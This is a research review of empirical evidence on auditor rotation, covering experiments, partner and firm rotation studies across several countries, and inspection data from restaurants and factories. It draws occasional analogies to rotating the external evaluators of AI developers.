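Experiments support rotation most directly as a remedy for attachment to one's own earlier judgments. In an experiment by Hatfield, Jackson and Vandervelde (2011), described by Van Elten, experienced auditors proposed a correction to an error that had been too small to matter the year before. Some had previously decided for themselves whether to waive the error, and others learned that a predecessor had waived it. Those who had waived it themselves proposed smaller corrections. In an experiment by Tan (1995), auditors judged a company's financial health after either making an earlier assessment themselves or reading someone else's. Those who had made the earlier assessment were more likely to remember facts that agreed with it.

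A judge may also behave differently when she knows she is about to leave. Arel, Brody and Pany (2006) told some accountants that their firm would have to give up a client after the current audit and that a successor would review their work. These accountants were more likely to say they would qualify their opinion, which means stating publicly that they disagreed with part of the accounts. Van Elten objects that the reminder about the successor made the desired answer rather obvious. In *Doing the Right Thing*, managers who expected to move to another business unit likewise reported more of the hidden problems that distorted performance measurement in their current unit.

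But Winn, in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, found that experienced auditors put in less effort in the year before mandatory partner rotation. A high risk of inspection by the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, reduced this drop. The results are compatible because Arel and colleagues asked what accountants would do about a known problem, while Winn measured how hard they would look for one. An outgoing evaluator may be more willing to report what she knows but less willing to start a new investigation.

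### How rotation looks to investors

Experiments on independence in appearance have produced conflicting results. In *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence*, non-professional investors saw no significant difference between replacing the audit firm after five years and replacing only the partner. They trusted auditors more when the company had a strong audit committee, the part of its board that oversees the audit. *Restoring public confidence in capital markets through auditor rotation* reports that firm rotation raised confidence in financial statements even where other controls were strong. Its participants had no particular incentive to think hard about their answers, and the materials left out information that real investors might use.

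### What the experiments leave out

Abbink's 30 rounds took a little under an hour, which is too short for people to form the kind of friendship that develops over six years. Games like this therefore probably understate the harm that personal ties do and the benefit of breaking them through rotation.

The experiments also leave out the time and effort newcomers need to learn the job, which makes rotation look better than it would in practice. This bias is probably stronger than the opposing one. In the market that Dopuch and colleagues built, even a new auditor receives her information without having to search for it. In the bribery game, an official needs no expertise to recognise the honest decision. Abbink acknowledges that the experiment omits training costs and the fact that rotated officials know less about current business.

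An experiment that gives judges the problems, instead of having them search, can detect the gain from rotation but not the loss. In the previous section's illustrative example, a first-year judge reports 95% of the problems she finds and a sixth-year judge reports 72%. If an experimenter hands both of them every problem, the first-year judge reports more. If they have to find the problems themselves, at rates of 50% and 83%, the first-year judge reports 47.5% of all the problems and the sixth-year judge reports 59.8%. Bowlin and colleagues did let auditors learn a manager's habits over 20 rounds, and rotation helped only under one of the two questions.

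Joe and Vandervelde (2007), whose work van Elten also reviews, came closer to measuring the loss. They had professional auditors look for fraud and other risks at an imaginary client. Some had first done a task that taught them about the client's business, and others had only read a colleague's papers from that task. Those who had done the task carried over more knowledge than those who had only read the papers. A good handover file therefore helps a successor but does not give her all the knowledge of the person who wrote it.

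The experiments also mostly leave out reputation. Real auditors may already avoid leniency for fear of lawsuits and scandal, but anonymous students have no reputation to protect, so the games leave more bias for rotation to correct. Players in the bribery game and in Bowlin and colleagues' experiment also changed partners every round, which is like replacing an auditor every year. A seven-year limit would interrupt far fewer relationships, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

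## Studies of audit partner rotation

Outside the laboratory, partner rotation replaces one senior person after several years and leaves the rest of the audit team in place.

### The rules

Partner rotation in the United States began in the 1970s, according to *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017). After Congress investigated the industry, the accountants' professional body told lead partners to leave an audit after seven years and let them return after two. The collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, led to a stricter rule. Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cut the limit to five years for both the lead partner and the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, added a five-year time-out before a partner can return. Years in the two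 roles count toward the same limit, so partners cannot extend their time on an audit by swapping roles.

IESBA's seven-year limit is looser. Its cooling-off period is also five years for the lead partner, but only three for the reviewer and two for other senior partners on the audit.

When the SEC consulted on its rule, many large audit firms supported rotation but wanted a shorter time-out, especially for reviewers. One critic replied that a partner could fill a short gap by serving as the client's "relationship partner" and then go back to leading the audit. Firth, Rui and Wu (2012) found in *Rotate Back or Not after Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation?* that Chinese partners who returned to a former client tended to treat it more favourably, attaching warnings or disagreements to their opinions less often. Companies that take back an old partner may be unusual in other ways, but the finding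 gives some support for a long time-out, since it suggests that the relationship can outlast a break.

### How researchers measure the quality of an audit

Outsiders cannot observe DeAngelo's two probabilities, that an auditor will find a problem and that the auditor will report it. Researchers therefore use indirect measures that should change with these probabilities, and each can mislead.

A restatement is a company's later correction of accounts that its auditor had approved. It is good evidence of a failed audit, but it only covers errors that somebody eventually discovers. If a new partner finds a three-year-old error, the company announces it in the new partner's first year, even though the failed audit was the old partner's. More announcements of old errors after a rotation therefore count in the new partner's favour, although more misstatements in the accounts from after the rotation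 would be evidence against the new partner.

Accruals are the part of profit that a company has not yet received in cash, such as sales it has booked but not collected. If a company reports $10 million of profit and took in $4 million of cash, its accruals are $6 million. If a statistical model based on its sales growth and equipment predicts accruals of $5 million, the other $1 million is abnormal. Managers can inflate profits by overstating accruals, so researchers read large abnormal accruals as a sign of a permissive auditor. But an unusual year in the business can also produce them. Many studies also ignore whether abnormal accruals are positive or negative, and so treat excessive caution the same as exaggeration.

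An audit adjustment is a correction that the auditor gets the client to make before publication. It is the closest of these measures to the judge's own work, and roughly:

adjustments = (errors in the draft) × (chance of finding each one) × (chance of insisting on a correction)

Audit adjustments are a weak measure of how tough an audit is because they depend on the manager's draft. A manager who expects a strict new partner may hand over a cleaner draft, and adjustments would then fall even though the audit had become tougher. Researchers also rarely see the drafts.

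Going-concern opinions mainly measure an auditor's willingness to report, since the signs that a company is failing are often obvious. However, an auditor may also issue one to protect herself from a lawsuit. These opinions are also rare, appearing in only 1.4% of the annual reports that Gipper and colleagues examined.

Regulators' inspections assess the audit itself. A published PCAOB finding means the auditor's evidence did not support her opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct.

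### The regulator's own records

American audit reports did not name the lead partner until 2017, so most earlier researchers had to guess when partners changed. *On the economics of mandatory audit partner rotation and tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used confidential PCAOB records that listed the partners on each audit and the hours they worked. The figures below come from the 2017 draft, which reached the same main conclusions. It covered 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The clients' partners changed 2,385 times at the five-year limit and another 1,467 times before it.

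The method compares each company with itself as its partner moves from year one to year five:

audit quality = *b* × (partner's year in post) + (the company's usual level) + (effects of the calendar year, the audit firm's tenure and changes in the company)

If familiarity did serious harm within five years, *b* should show quality falling. For total accruals, which averaged 8.9% of a company's assets, *b* was almost exactly zero, and Gipper and colleagues could have detected a change of 0.07% of assets a year. In the simplest version of the calculation, quality improved with tenure, but that effect vanished once they allowed for the audit firm's tenure, its risk rating of the client and more details of the client's business. In smaller studies that lack such data, differences between clients may look like effects of tenure.

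Misstated accounts, going-concern opinions, fraud scores and inspection findings also showed no significant trend, but the evidence from inspections is much less precise. The PCAOB had inspected only about 1,560 of the audits, and it found fault with 34% of them. That rate rose by an estimated 0.5 percentage points per year of tenure, but the margin of error allows for a little over 2 points a year, or about nine points between the first year and the fifth. The rate of major findings in the audit firms' own inspections averaged 8.8% and rose by 0.8 points per year of tenure. Chance alone would produce a trend that strong about one time in 11, and a result like that is likely to appear somewhere in a study with so many measures. Still, these two measures are the closest to the audit itself, and both point toward lower quality as tenure lengthens.

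The study found a clear increase in the restatements companies announced in the two years after a rotation, which is what would happen if new partners were finding old errors. It found little other sign of a fresh-look effect.

Rotation did affect hours and fees. The whole team worked 2.2% more hours in a partner's first year than in the third, or about 140 extra hours on a typical audit of 6,530 hours. The fee was 1.4% lower in the first year than in the third. Clients apparently used the change of partner to bargain, since the drop was significant only in cities where audit firms compete closely. Fees then recovered while hours fell, so each audit became more profitable as the partner's tenure grew.

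By the fifth year, the lead partner was working about 15% fewer hours than in the third. This looks like the drop in effort before rotation that Winn found in an experiment. A partner may work fewer hours because she knows the client or because she checks less carefully, and we cannot tell which from time records alone. Audit quality stayed steady, which favours the first explanation, but only as far as the quality measures can be trusted.

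### Shadowing

Some of the lead partner's missing hours probably went to the successor. Audit firms know years in advance when a partner must leave. For a large client, the transition can start up to two years ahead, and the incoming partner shadows the outgoing one through the audit. Gipper told CFO Dive, a trade news site, that firms spend money on this preparation to reduce disruption.

The time records fit this account. At larger clients, the combined hours of all partners rose by about 4% in the outgoing lead partner's last year, even though the lead partner's own hours fell by about 16%. The new lead partner then needed no extra time in the first year. Smaller clients showed no sign of shadowing, and their new lead partners worked nearly 6% more hours in their first year than in their third. The inference is indirect because the PCAOB collected all partners' hours as one figure until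 2011 and only the lead partner's from 2012, so no single audit shows both the rise in combined hours and the fall in the lead partner's hours.

Shadowing preserves client-specific knowledge, but it may make the successor's view less fresh. She learns from the outgoing partner which risks matter and which oddities have innocent explanations, and she meets the client's managers with that partner present. She may have adopted the group's outlook before she takes over.

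Rotations that replace more people at once give this idea some support. Clients were about two percentage points more likely to announce a restatement in the first year after both the lead and review partners changed than after other rotations. The new pair also reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls more often. But an audit firm may replace both partners because it already suspects trouble, in which case the problems led to the rotation.

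### Why other studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used Chinese data on audit adjustments and found better audits around mandatory rotation. Adjustments were more frequent in the incoming partner's first year, as the fresh-look effect would predict, and in the departing partner's last year, when a successor was about to read the file.

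That last-year effect could hide the benefit of rotation from other researchers. If a rotation rule improves audits in both the old partner's final year and the new partner's first year, comparing those two years will show no change.

*U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found that misstatements were as common after a rotation as before, but that companies discovered and announced more of them. New partners therefore seem to have been better at finding old errors than at preventing new ones. Companies also set aside more after a rotation against tax benefits they might never be able to use, a cautious judgment that a new partner may well have pressed for.

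Carey and Simnett (2006) studied audits of Australian companies in 1995, when no rule required partners to rotate. Partners who had served for more than seven years were less likely to issue going-concern opinions, but their clients' abnormal accruals were no different. A study that measured only accruals would have found no problem with long tenure.

The effect of rotation also depends on the country. American auditors face lawsuits, a dedicated inspector and scrutiny from many investors and analysts, all of which may restrain a partner who is friendly with a client before rotation does. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, tested a version of this idea within China. Among 273 companies, audit quality improved for three years after forced rotation, mostly in provinces with weak legal institutions and many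 competing audit firms. It did not improve where the law was better developed or a few big firms dominated. This suggests that rotation partly substitutes for other checks on auditors.

National differences cannot explain all the conflicting results, because studies of Taiwan alone disagree. One found that audit quality rose with a partner's tenure, and another that it rose and then fell. Chi, Huang, Liao and Xie (2009) found no change in quality after forced rotation there. The literature is also hard to tally. Gipper and colleagues list that 2009 paper once as a null result and once among the studies that support a fresh look.

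Whether the partner change was mandatory also matters. In the American records, 38% of changes within the same audit firm came before the limit, and many of these were not routine. Severe inspection findings were about 14 percentage points more likely than usual in the year before an early change that had no obvious explanation such as retirement or promotion. Gipper, Hail and Leuz confirm the link in *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations* and find that it is stronger for less experienced partners. A researcher who mixed mandatory and early changes would see poor audits before the change and ordinary ones after it, and might credit the new partner for the improvement.

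Audit firms can also replace a partner early for being too strict. Gipper and colleagues mention that Arthur Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron, and that KPMG removed Ronald Safran from Xerox after Safran challenged the company's accounting. Safran later settled an SEC case over earlier Xerox audits, so the same partner can be lenient at one time and strict at another. A fixed rotation date makes it harder to present such a removal as routine.

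Wrong rotation dates are another problem. Sharma, Tanyi and Litt (2017), in *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation*, found higher fees and later audit reports after partner rotations in the US, and found both again after subsequent rotations. The PCAOB records instead show a fall in fees. But Sharma and colleagues assumed that partners left only at the five-year limit, and the records show that this was often untrue.

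In *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, Kuang, Li and colleagues collected rotations by hand from company filings instead of inferring them. They found 171 between 2003 and 2019, according to CFO Dive. Audit quality did not improve after these rotations. The only significant result was an increase in misstatements, particularly when the audit firm was also fairly new to the client. That makes sense if a new partner normally relies on colleagues who know the company, since a new firm has few of them.

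### Is familiarity harmless, or does the limit work?

Nobody in the PCAOB records led an audit for a sixth year. The finding that quality held steady for five years is therefore compatible with several different stories, which part ways only if someone lifts the limit:

| Why quality might stay level for five years | What would happen under a ten-year limit |
|---|---|
| Familiarity does little harm to auditors whom others watch closely | Quality stays level or improves |
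| The harm is real but starts late | Quality falls after the fifth year or so |
| Growing leniency cancels out growing knowledge | Quality falls once the partner has little left to learn |
| Partners stay careful because a successor is coming | Quality may fall from the start |

A limit on tenure could easily hide harm that would appear only in later years. In the theory section's worked example, quality is still close to its peak in the fifth year and drops in the sixth. A researcher using data from a country with a five-year limit would not see that drop.

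Evidence from partners without a legal limit leans toward harm appearing late in their tenure. It includes the long-serving Australians and partners who audit American charities and other not-for-profits, where the law does not require rotation and audit firms usually move partners after seven years by their own policy. Fitzgerald, Omer and Thompson (2015) examined auditors' reports on these organizations' internal controls, and their results suggested that partners grew more lenient with tenure. But charities have no shareholders to sue the auditor, so the missing limit may not explain the leniency. The Australian data are also three decades old. Together these studies make it somewhat more likely that the American limit prevents harm than that there is no harm to prevent, but they provide little evidence on whether the limit should be five, seven or nine years. Gipper and colleagues warn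 that a longer term might have produced the same results.

The records give firmer evidence about the drawbacks of rotation. Mandatory rotation every five years added a couple of percent to audit hours in the first year, and most measures showed no decline in quality. This is partly because of how audits are staffed. The lead partner supplies only about 4.5% of the hours on a typical audit, and the rest of the team can stay. An embedded evaluator who tests an AI developer's monitoring systems alone, as METR's did, supplies nearly all the hours. Replacing that evaluator would bring a fresher perspective than replacing an audit partner does, but would also lose far more of the knowledge gained on the job.

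A better test would follow partners past the fifth year under otherwise similar rules. Researchers could study the sixth and seventh years of partners in countries that use IESBA's seven-year limit, provided they can see adjustments or inspection findings and not just published accounts. The test would still be limited because every partner in the data would know that a successor was coming.

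## Studies of audit firm rotation

Partner rotation keeps the audit team, which knows the client, but it also keeps the firm's motive to hide its old mistakes, while firm rotation removes both.

### Nine years in Italy

Most of the useful evidence comes from Italy, which introduced firm rotation by decree in 1975 and extended it to all listed companies by the mid-1980s. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) explains that under the original rule a company appointed its audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, after which it had to change firms. The company also had to keep the firm for each full three-year term, so Italy combined retention with rotation, as did one of the markets in Dopuch and colleagues' experiment.

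The large majority of listed companies kept their auditor for all nine years. This helps researchers, because most changes happened when the limit arrived rather than after a quarrel between auditor and client.

Italian auditors also faced a lower risk of lawsuits than American ones. Italy scores 6.22 on an index of litigation risk, the same as France and Germany, while the United States scores 15. Rotation may therefore have had more room to improve audits in Italy than it would in the United States.

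In 2006 Italy replaced the three renewable terms with a single nine-year appointment. It also limited the partner to six years, a limit it raised to seven in 2013.

### What a change of firm costs

In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) used Italian data on audit fees and hours. Zanella's *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule* lists the three harms they looked for: the outgoing firm might stop trying, the client might pay more, and the incoming firm might miss things while it learned.

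There was no sign that outgoing firms reduced their effort, but they charged 7% more than normal in their final year. Incoming firms charged 16% less than normal while working 17% more hours. If a normal audit takes 1,000 hours and costs €100,000, the client pays about €107,000 in the old firm's last year and €84,000 in the new firm's first. The new firm works 1,170 hours for that money, so it earns about €72 an hour instead of €100.

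The first-year discount looks like the low-balling that DeAngelo described. Fees later rose above normal by more than enough to cancel it, so first-year fees alone would wrongly suggest that rotation saves companies money.

A 17% increase in hours is also far more than the 2.2% that Gipper and colleagues found in an American partner's first year. The two studies used different countries and baselines, so the comparison is rough, but method alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Audit fees also don't include the time a client's staff spend explaining the business to new auditors. In *What Do We Know About Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation?*, Ewelt-Knauer, Gold and Pott (2012) mention a figure of 20% for the increase in audit costs but warn that the true cost is hard to determine.

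Some of the lost knowledge can be saved. Tapestry Networks' *Audit firm retendering and rotation* recommends that the two firms overlap long enough for them to talk and for the new firm to review the old firm's working papers. This resembles the shadowing that audit firms arrange for partners, except that the two firms are competitors.

Better audits might justify the higher costs, but Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a company changed audit firms than in later years. They concluded that the Italian evidence does not support mandatory rotation.

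### One pattern, two explanations

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta reached a more favorable conclusion about the same rule. They examined 1,184 annual reports from 1985 to 2004 by 171 non-financial companies, all audited by large firms. The figures here come from a working-paper version. They asked how conservative the accounts were, meaning how far the accounts leaned toward understating rather than overstating profit.

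The main measure is a form of abnormal accruals that compares a company's working capital, such as unsold stock and unpaid customer bills, with the amount expected from its sales. If sales grow by 10%, working capital of €20 million should grow to €22 million. If the company reports €25 million, the extra €3 million is abnormal. Abnormal working capital was lower in an audit firm's last three years with a client than in its first three, by an average of 1.2% of sales. Companies also recognised losses sooner, and share prices responded more strongly to reported earnings, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

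The two studies describe much the same pattern, in which audits are weak in the early years and strong in the late years. They disagree about the cause, and one counts against the rule while the other counts in its favour.

One possibility is that auditors learn about the client over time, so a firm in its eighth year has useful knowledge that is lost when the rule forces it out. The other is that auditors behave better when they are about to leave. An Italian firm hoped for reappointment during its first six years, but in its last term it could not be reappointed and knew that a rival would soon be reading the accounts. In 2011 the PCAOB quoted a version of this argument, which held that Arthur Andersen would have had a very different relationship with Enron in 1996 if it had known that a competitor was arriving in 1997.

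The cause matters a great deal for policy:

| | If auditors improve by learning | If auditors improve because they must leave |
|---|---|---|
| When quality should rise most | Early in the nine years | In the last term |
| What would happen without a limit | Quality would stay high | The good last term would never come |
| Effect of the single nine-year appointment from 2006 | The rise should continue | The rise should shrink, since no renewal is at stake |

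Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) say in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* that these results cannot separate the two explanations. However, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found in a simple comparison of averages that the first and second terms did not differ significantly, although learning should have made the most difference there. This is some evidence for the effect of leaving over learning.

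The disciplinary record favours learning. Between 1992 and 2004, 58% of the suspensions that Italy's stock market regulator imposed on audit partners concerned firms in their first three years with a client. Those years made up only about 39% of the audits in the study's sample, so suspensions were roughly twice as common per audit as in later years. (The sample is not the full population of listed companies, so this is only an estimate.)

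Both explanations may be partly right. The suspensions concern auditors suspected of not applying auditing standards properly, which in DeAngelo's formula mostly affects the chance of finding a problem. Conservative accounts depend more on the auditor's willingness to insist on a correction. A firm could get better at finding problems during its first few years and then insist more firmly on correcting them as its exit approached.

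Horton and colleagues found some evidence that, between 1993 and 2005, quality rose in the year before a forced change, but they did not report the same for the period after the 2006 reform. This would fit the idea that fear of losing the renewal had been holding auditors back. But listed companies also moved to international accounting standards in 2005, which could also have contributed to the difference.

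It is also unclear whether more conservative accounts are better. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta traced the trend year by year and found that it came mainly from companies whose abnormal working capital was already negative and became more so. A study that measured the size of abnormal working capital but ignored its sign would count that as a decline in quality. Investors still get an inaccurate figure when profit is understated. Greater caution near the end of a term might be welcome in someone judging whether an AI model is safe to release, but it would still need supporting evidence.

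### Changing the partner and the firm

Since 2006 Italian companies have had to change both partners and firms, which let Horton and colleagues estimate what each adds. They studied 227 companies from 2006 to 2012. The lead partner changed 150 times under the rules, and in 76 of those cases the firm changed too. Because a new firm always brings a new partner, the calculation splits the result in two:

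effect of a new firm = (effect of a new partner) + (extra effect of changing the firm)

A new partner was associated with a large improvement. The absolute value of abnormal working capital fell by 36% of its average, and two other measures fell by 26%. Changing the firm as well brought no further gain and made one of the three measures significantly worse. Share prices also followed earnings more closely after a change of partner, but a change of firm removed that benefit.

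One reading is that partner rotation works and firm rotation wastes money, because the loss of knowledge at a new firm cancels out the benefit of its partner's fresh look. Horton and colleagues offer another, that partner rotation works in Italy because a rival firm will eventually take over the audit. In their account, both the outgoing and the incoming partner know that an outsider will one day see the results of their work, and neither can count on the firm to keep a mistake quiet.

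The American records fit this second reading fairly well, since partners there rotate with no prospect of a rival firm taking over the audit, and Gipper and colleagues found almost no change in quality. But Italy has never had partner rotation on its own, so the comparison is between two countries with very different courts and regulators.

The Italian effect may also be larger than routine rotation would produce. Forty of the 150 partner changes happened in 2006, when the new limit removed partners who had already served six years or more. Some of those partners may have been with their clients for an unusually long time, leaving their successors more to correct.

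Limits on firm tenure and partner tenure can also interact badly. If a firm may stay for nine years and a partner for seven, a partner who serves the full seven leaves only two years for a successor. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality under partners who had the shorter period. They had predicted that these partners would put less effort into learning about the client, because they had fewer years to benefit from it, and that too little of the previous partner's unwritten knowledge would reach them.

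Splitting the same nine years into terms of five and four would be better, because nobody would serve a term of only two years. When individual AI evaluators and their organisation have different limits, it is useful to check how the individual terms fit within the organisation's.

### South Korea

South Korea required audit firm rotation from 2006 to 2010. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) compared audits after a forced change of firm with audits from long-standing relationships before 2006 and with audits after voluntary changes under the new rule. Abnormal accruals did not differ significantly in either comparison.

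Audit fees after a forced change of auditor were higher than fees before the rule, but lower than those of companies that kept their auditor in the same period. This again suggests a discount for new clients. Fees and audit hours also rose at companies that had not been forced to change, which Kwon and colleagues interpret as a sign that the rule affected the whole market. Auditors who expect a successor may well work harder from the start, but because this is a before-and-after comparison, the rise could also reflect anything else that made Korean audits more expensive in those years.

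In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality*, Choi, Lim and Mali (2017) found that longer auditor tenure generally went with better audits in Korea. They concluded that mandatory rotation had failed to do what its designers wanted.

Another Korean measure looks more promising. The regulator could impose a new auditor on companies it considered likely to manipulate their results, and Kim and Yi (2009) found that these companies manipulated their earnings less afterwards. The companies had already attracted suspicion, so they had more room to improve than most. Still, imposing an auditor avoids the problem that Lu and Sivaramakrishnan modelled, in which a company forced to change auditors looks for another lenient one.

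### What 128 studies add up to

Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, reviewed 128 studies of partner and firm rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Florio counted 43 with results in favour of rotation, 41 against, 33 neutral, and 11 with different results for partner and firm rotation. Of the 92 studies mainly about audit quality, 32 were in favour, 29 against, 22 neutral and 9 mixed.

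A tally like this is a poor guide to whether rotation works because it gives a survey of a few dozen people the same weight as a study of tens of thousands of company accounts. Most of the research on firm rotation also did not observe mandatory rotation. Of the 80 studies that looked only at firm rotation, 52 came from countries that had never required it, including 26 from the United States.

In countries without mandatory rotation, researchers mostly looked at how long each company had kept its auditor and inferred what a limit would do. American studies tended to find better accounts and less fraud under longer tenure. But where changes are voluntary, selection bias can make long relationships look healthier than they are. These studies also can't measure the effect of an auditor's last term before a required change, which seemed to matter in Italy, because the auditors had no fixed end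 date.

Other American researchers studied what happened when Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and its clients all had to find new auditors at once. Their results conflict. The replacement firms also had a special reason to check everything, because they were taking over from a disgraced auditor.

Florio found more favourable results in countries that had used the rule, such as Italy, Brazil and Turkey, though South Korea and Indonesia were exceptions. The few experiments that simulated firm rotation also did not show the harm that the tenure studies had implied. These results weaken the case against rotation but give less support for adopting it.

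Some of the review's classifications also look doubtful. Florio says the 2015 Italian study found that quality improved for clients of smaller audit firms, but the study's abstract reports lower quality after rotation, and Florio elsewhere cites it as an example of research limited to the largest firms. Florio also counts Spanish studies as strong evidence that firm rotation makes auditors more independent, although Spain dropped its rule before any forced changes took place. The two-study difference between 43 and 41 means little if even a few entries are wrong.

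In a newer and less favourable assessment, *Auditor rotation*, Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026) conclude that recent studies of actual forced changes show limited or negative effects from firm rotation, and that partner rotation may offer a better balance. They know the evidence well, but one or both of them worked on several of the main Italian studies, so their assessment is not fully independent. On the present evidence, replacing the firm has a clear disadvantage in the first few years, and any benefit comes mostly from auditors knowing that they will be replaced.

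### Who requires it

Governments have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. The European Commission argued in 2010 that partner rotation was not enough, because a new partner would rarely criticise a colleague's work and a departing partner might take clients with them. It proposed limiting each firm's tenure to six years, or nine in some cases. The European Parliament then discussed limits of 25 and 21 years.

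The result was Regulation 537/2014, which took effect in June 2016. It limits auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers to ten years, after which they must wait four years before auditing the same company again. Member states may allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender after the first ten, or 24 if two or more firms audit it jointly. The existing auditor can win the tender, so a company may keep the same firm for 20 years. Competition may hold down the firm's fees, but no new auditor examines the accounts in that time.

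American regulators considered firm rotation several times and never adopted it. In 2003 Congress's audit office advised waiting to see how the post-Enron reforms worked. The PCAOB reopened the question in 2011 and received 684 comment letters, most of them hostile. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring rotation, and the PCAOB abandoned the idea in early 2014. Since then, the pressure has been toward lighter rules. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission plans to ease audit rules introduced after Enron, and that accounting firms are trying to protect the fees those rules bring them.

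South Africa's audit regulator announced in 2017 that from 2023 audit firms would have to rotate after at most ten years with a client. The Supreme Court of Appeal struck the rule down in May 2023, weeks after it took effect, because the regulator had exceeded its legal powers. The court did not rule on whether rotation improves audits.

Before South Africa's rotation rule began, auditors and finance chiefs predicted higher costs for both sides. Some companies changed audit firms early, in anticipation of the rule. According to a 2022 study that Florio reviews, their audit committee chairs later reported that the fresh perspective was more useful, and the loss of the old firm's knowledge less damaging, than they had expected. These companies may have been better prepared than the rest, and the chairs had chosen the new firms themselves, which may have made their reports more favorable. Still,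 the findings are a reason for caution about surveys that ask people to predict the effects of a rule they dislike.

Other countries have tried compromises. When Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues surveyed them in 2012, India required the partner and half the audit team to rotate, which would keep some knowledge of the client while replacing more than one person. Poland and Serbia required firm rotation in sectors such as banking and insurance. Saudi Arabia relaxed its rule for financial companies, on the theory that auditors need longer to understand such complex businesses. Canada, Greece, Latvia and the Czech Republic had all abandoned earlier rules, though Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues say the countries' reasons are poorly documented.

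### Running out of firms

European regulators hoped that firm rotation would reduce the dominance of the four largest audit firms, since every forced change gives a smaller competitor a chance to bid. Critics expected large companies to switch among those four instead. All seven studies of market concentration in Florio's review were unfavorable to rotation, but none of them examined a market where rotation was mandatory. As of 2022, nobody had measured the European reform's effect on concentration.

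After about two decades of mandatory rotation in Italy, big firms still audited more than 90% of the country's listed companies. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the rule, but rotation didn't open the market to smaller firms. An antitrust investigation in 2000 found that large Italian audit firms had colluded on fees. Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues take the evidence from Italy and South Korea to suggest that rotation may reduce competition.

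Mandatory rotation can leave a company with little choice of auditor. In an invented case, a multinational bank needs one of four large audit firms. Its present auditor must leave, a second firm sells it consulting services that an auditor may not provide, and a third has too few banking specialists free. The bank can invite only one bidder, which has little reason to offer a good price or its best staff.

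A small pool of firms may also weaken the main benefit of rotation. If the same few firms keep replacing one another, a firm that exposes a rival's mistakes can expect that rival to inspect its own work later. That could make all the firms more careful, or it could discourage them from reporting each other's past mistakes.

Jha (2026), in *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'*, reports that Australia may split up its largest accounting firms. Six years earlier, a parliamentary committee there recommended that companies put their audits out to tender every ten years or explain why not.

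Gietzmann and Sen argued in a 2002 theoretical paper that mandatory rotation is worth its costs only in thin markets, where an auditor depends so heavily on a few clients that it can't risk offending them. But those markets often have the fewest qualified replacements. The evaluation of advanced AI models is one such market. An AI developer that had to replace METR after a fixed term would find few other organisations with experience of testing a developer's internal systems, and some of those might already be working for that developer.

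## Field data on repeat inspections and rotated staff outside financial audit

Inspection records can show the effect of familiarity more directly than company accounts. They list what an inspector found at a site on a given day, and a different inspector often makes the next visit. A researcher can therefore compare the findings of an inspector who had visited a kitchen or factory before with those of one who had not.

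### Restaurants

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) compares new and returning inspectors in restaurant hygiene inspections in Florida. Raw violation counts are misleading because inspectors differ in how strict they are and in what they care about. If one inspector usually records 8 violations and her replacement usually records 10, the count rises by 2 at the handover even if both are as attentive as ever. After allowing for these differences, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had reported on her second visit.

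Jin and Lee think the likely cause is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. The timing supports this explanation, because an inspector has had little time to befriend the owner by her second visit. If one earlier visit is enough to reduce her attention, a tenure limit of five or seven years comes far too late to prevent the decline.

A checklist may recover some of that attention without replacing anyone. Florida gave its inspectors handheld devices that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. Using inspections from 2003 to 2009, Lee and Jin found in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* that the devices increased detected violations by 11%. This fits Bowlin and colleagues' suggestion that a well-chosen prompt can be a cheaper remedy than rotation.

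### Factories

Many multinational brands pay "social auditors" to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 such audits, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009, at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. An average audit reported 6.5 violations. Teams reported about 4% fewer violations if at least one member had audited the factory before.

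A simple comparison would have exaggerated this effect, because returning auditors can appear only at a factory's second or later audit, and factories fix some of their problems between audits. On average, auditors found 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. Short and colleagues therefore compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. The auditing company also told them that it chose auditors based on languages, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, so selection bias is less of a worry here than in studies of financial auditors.

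The 4% may understate what happens when a whole team is familiar with a factory. One returning member was enough to count, so newcomers often worked beside her, and visits before 2004 did not count at all. Even so, other features of an audit mattered as much or more:

| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The factory or its agent pays, not the brand | 0.6 fewer |
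| The best-trained auditor has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team is all women, not all men | 0.35 more |
| The team has both women and men, not only men | Nearly 0.5 more |

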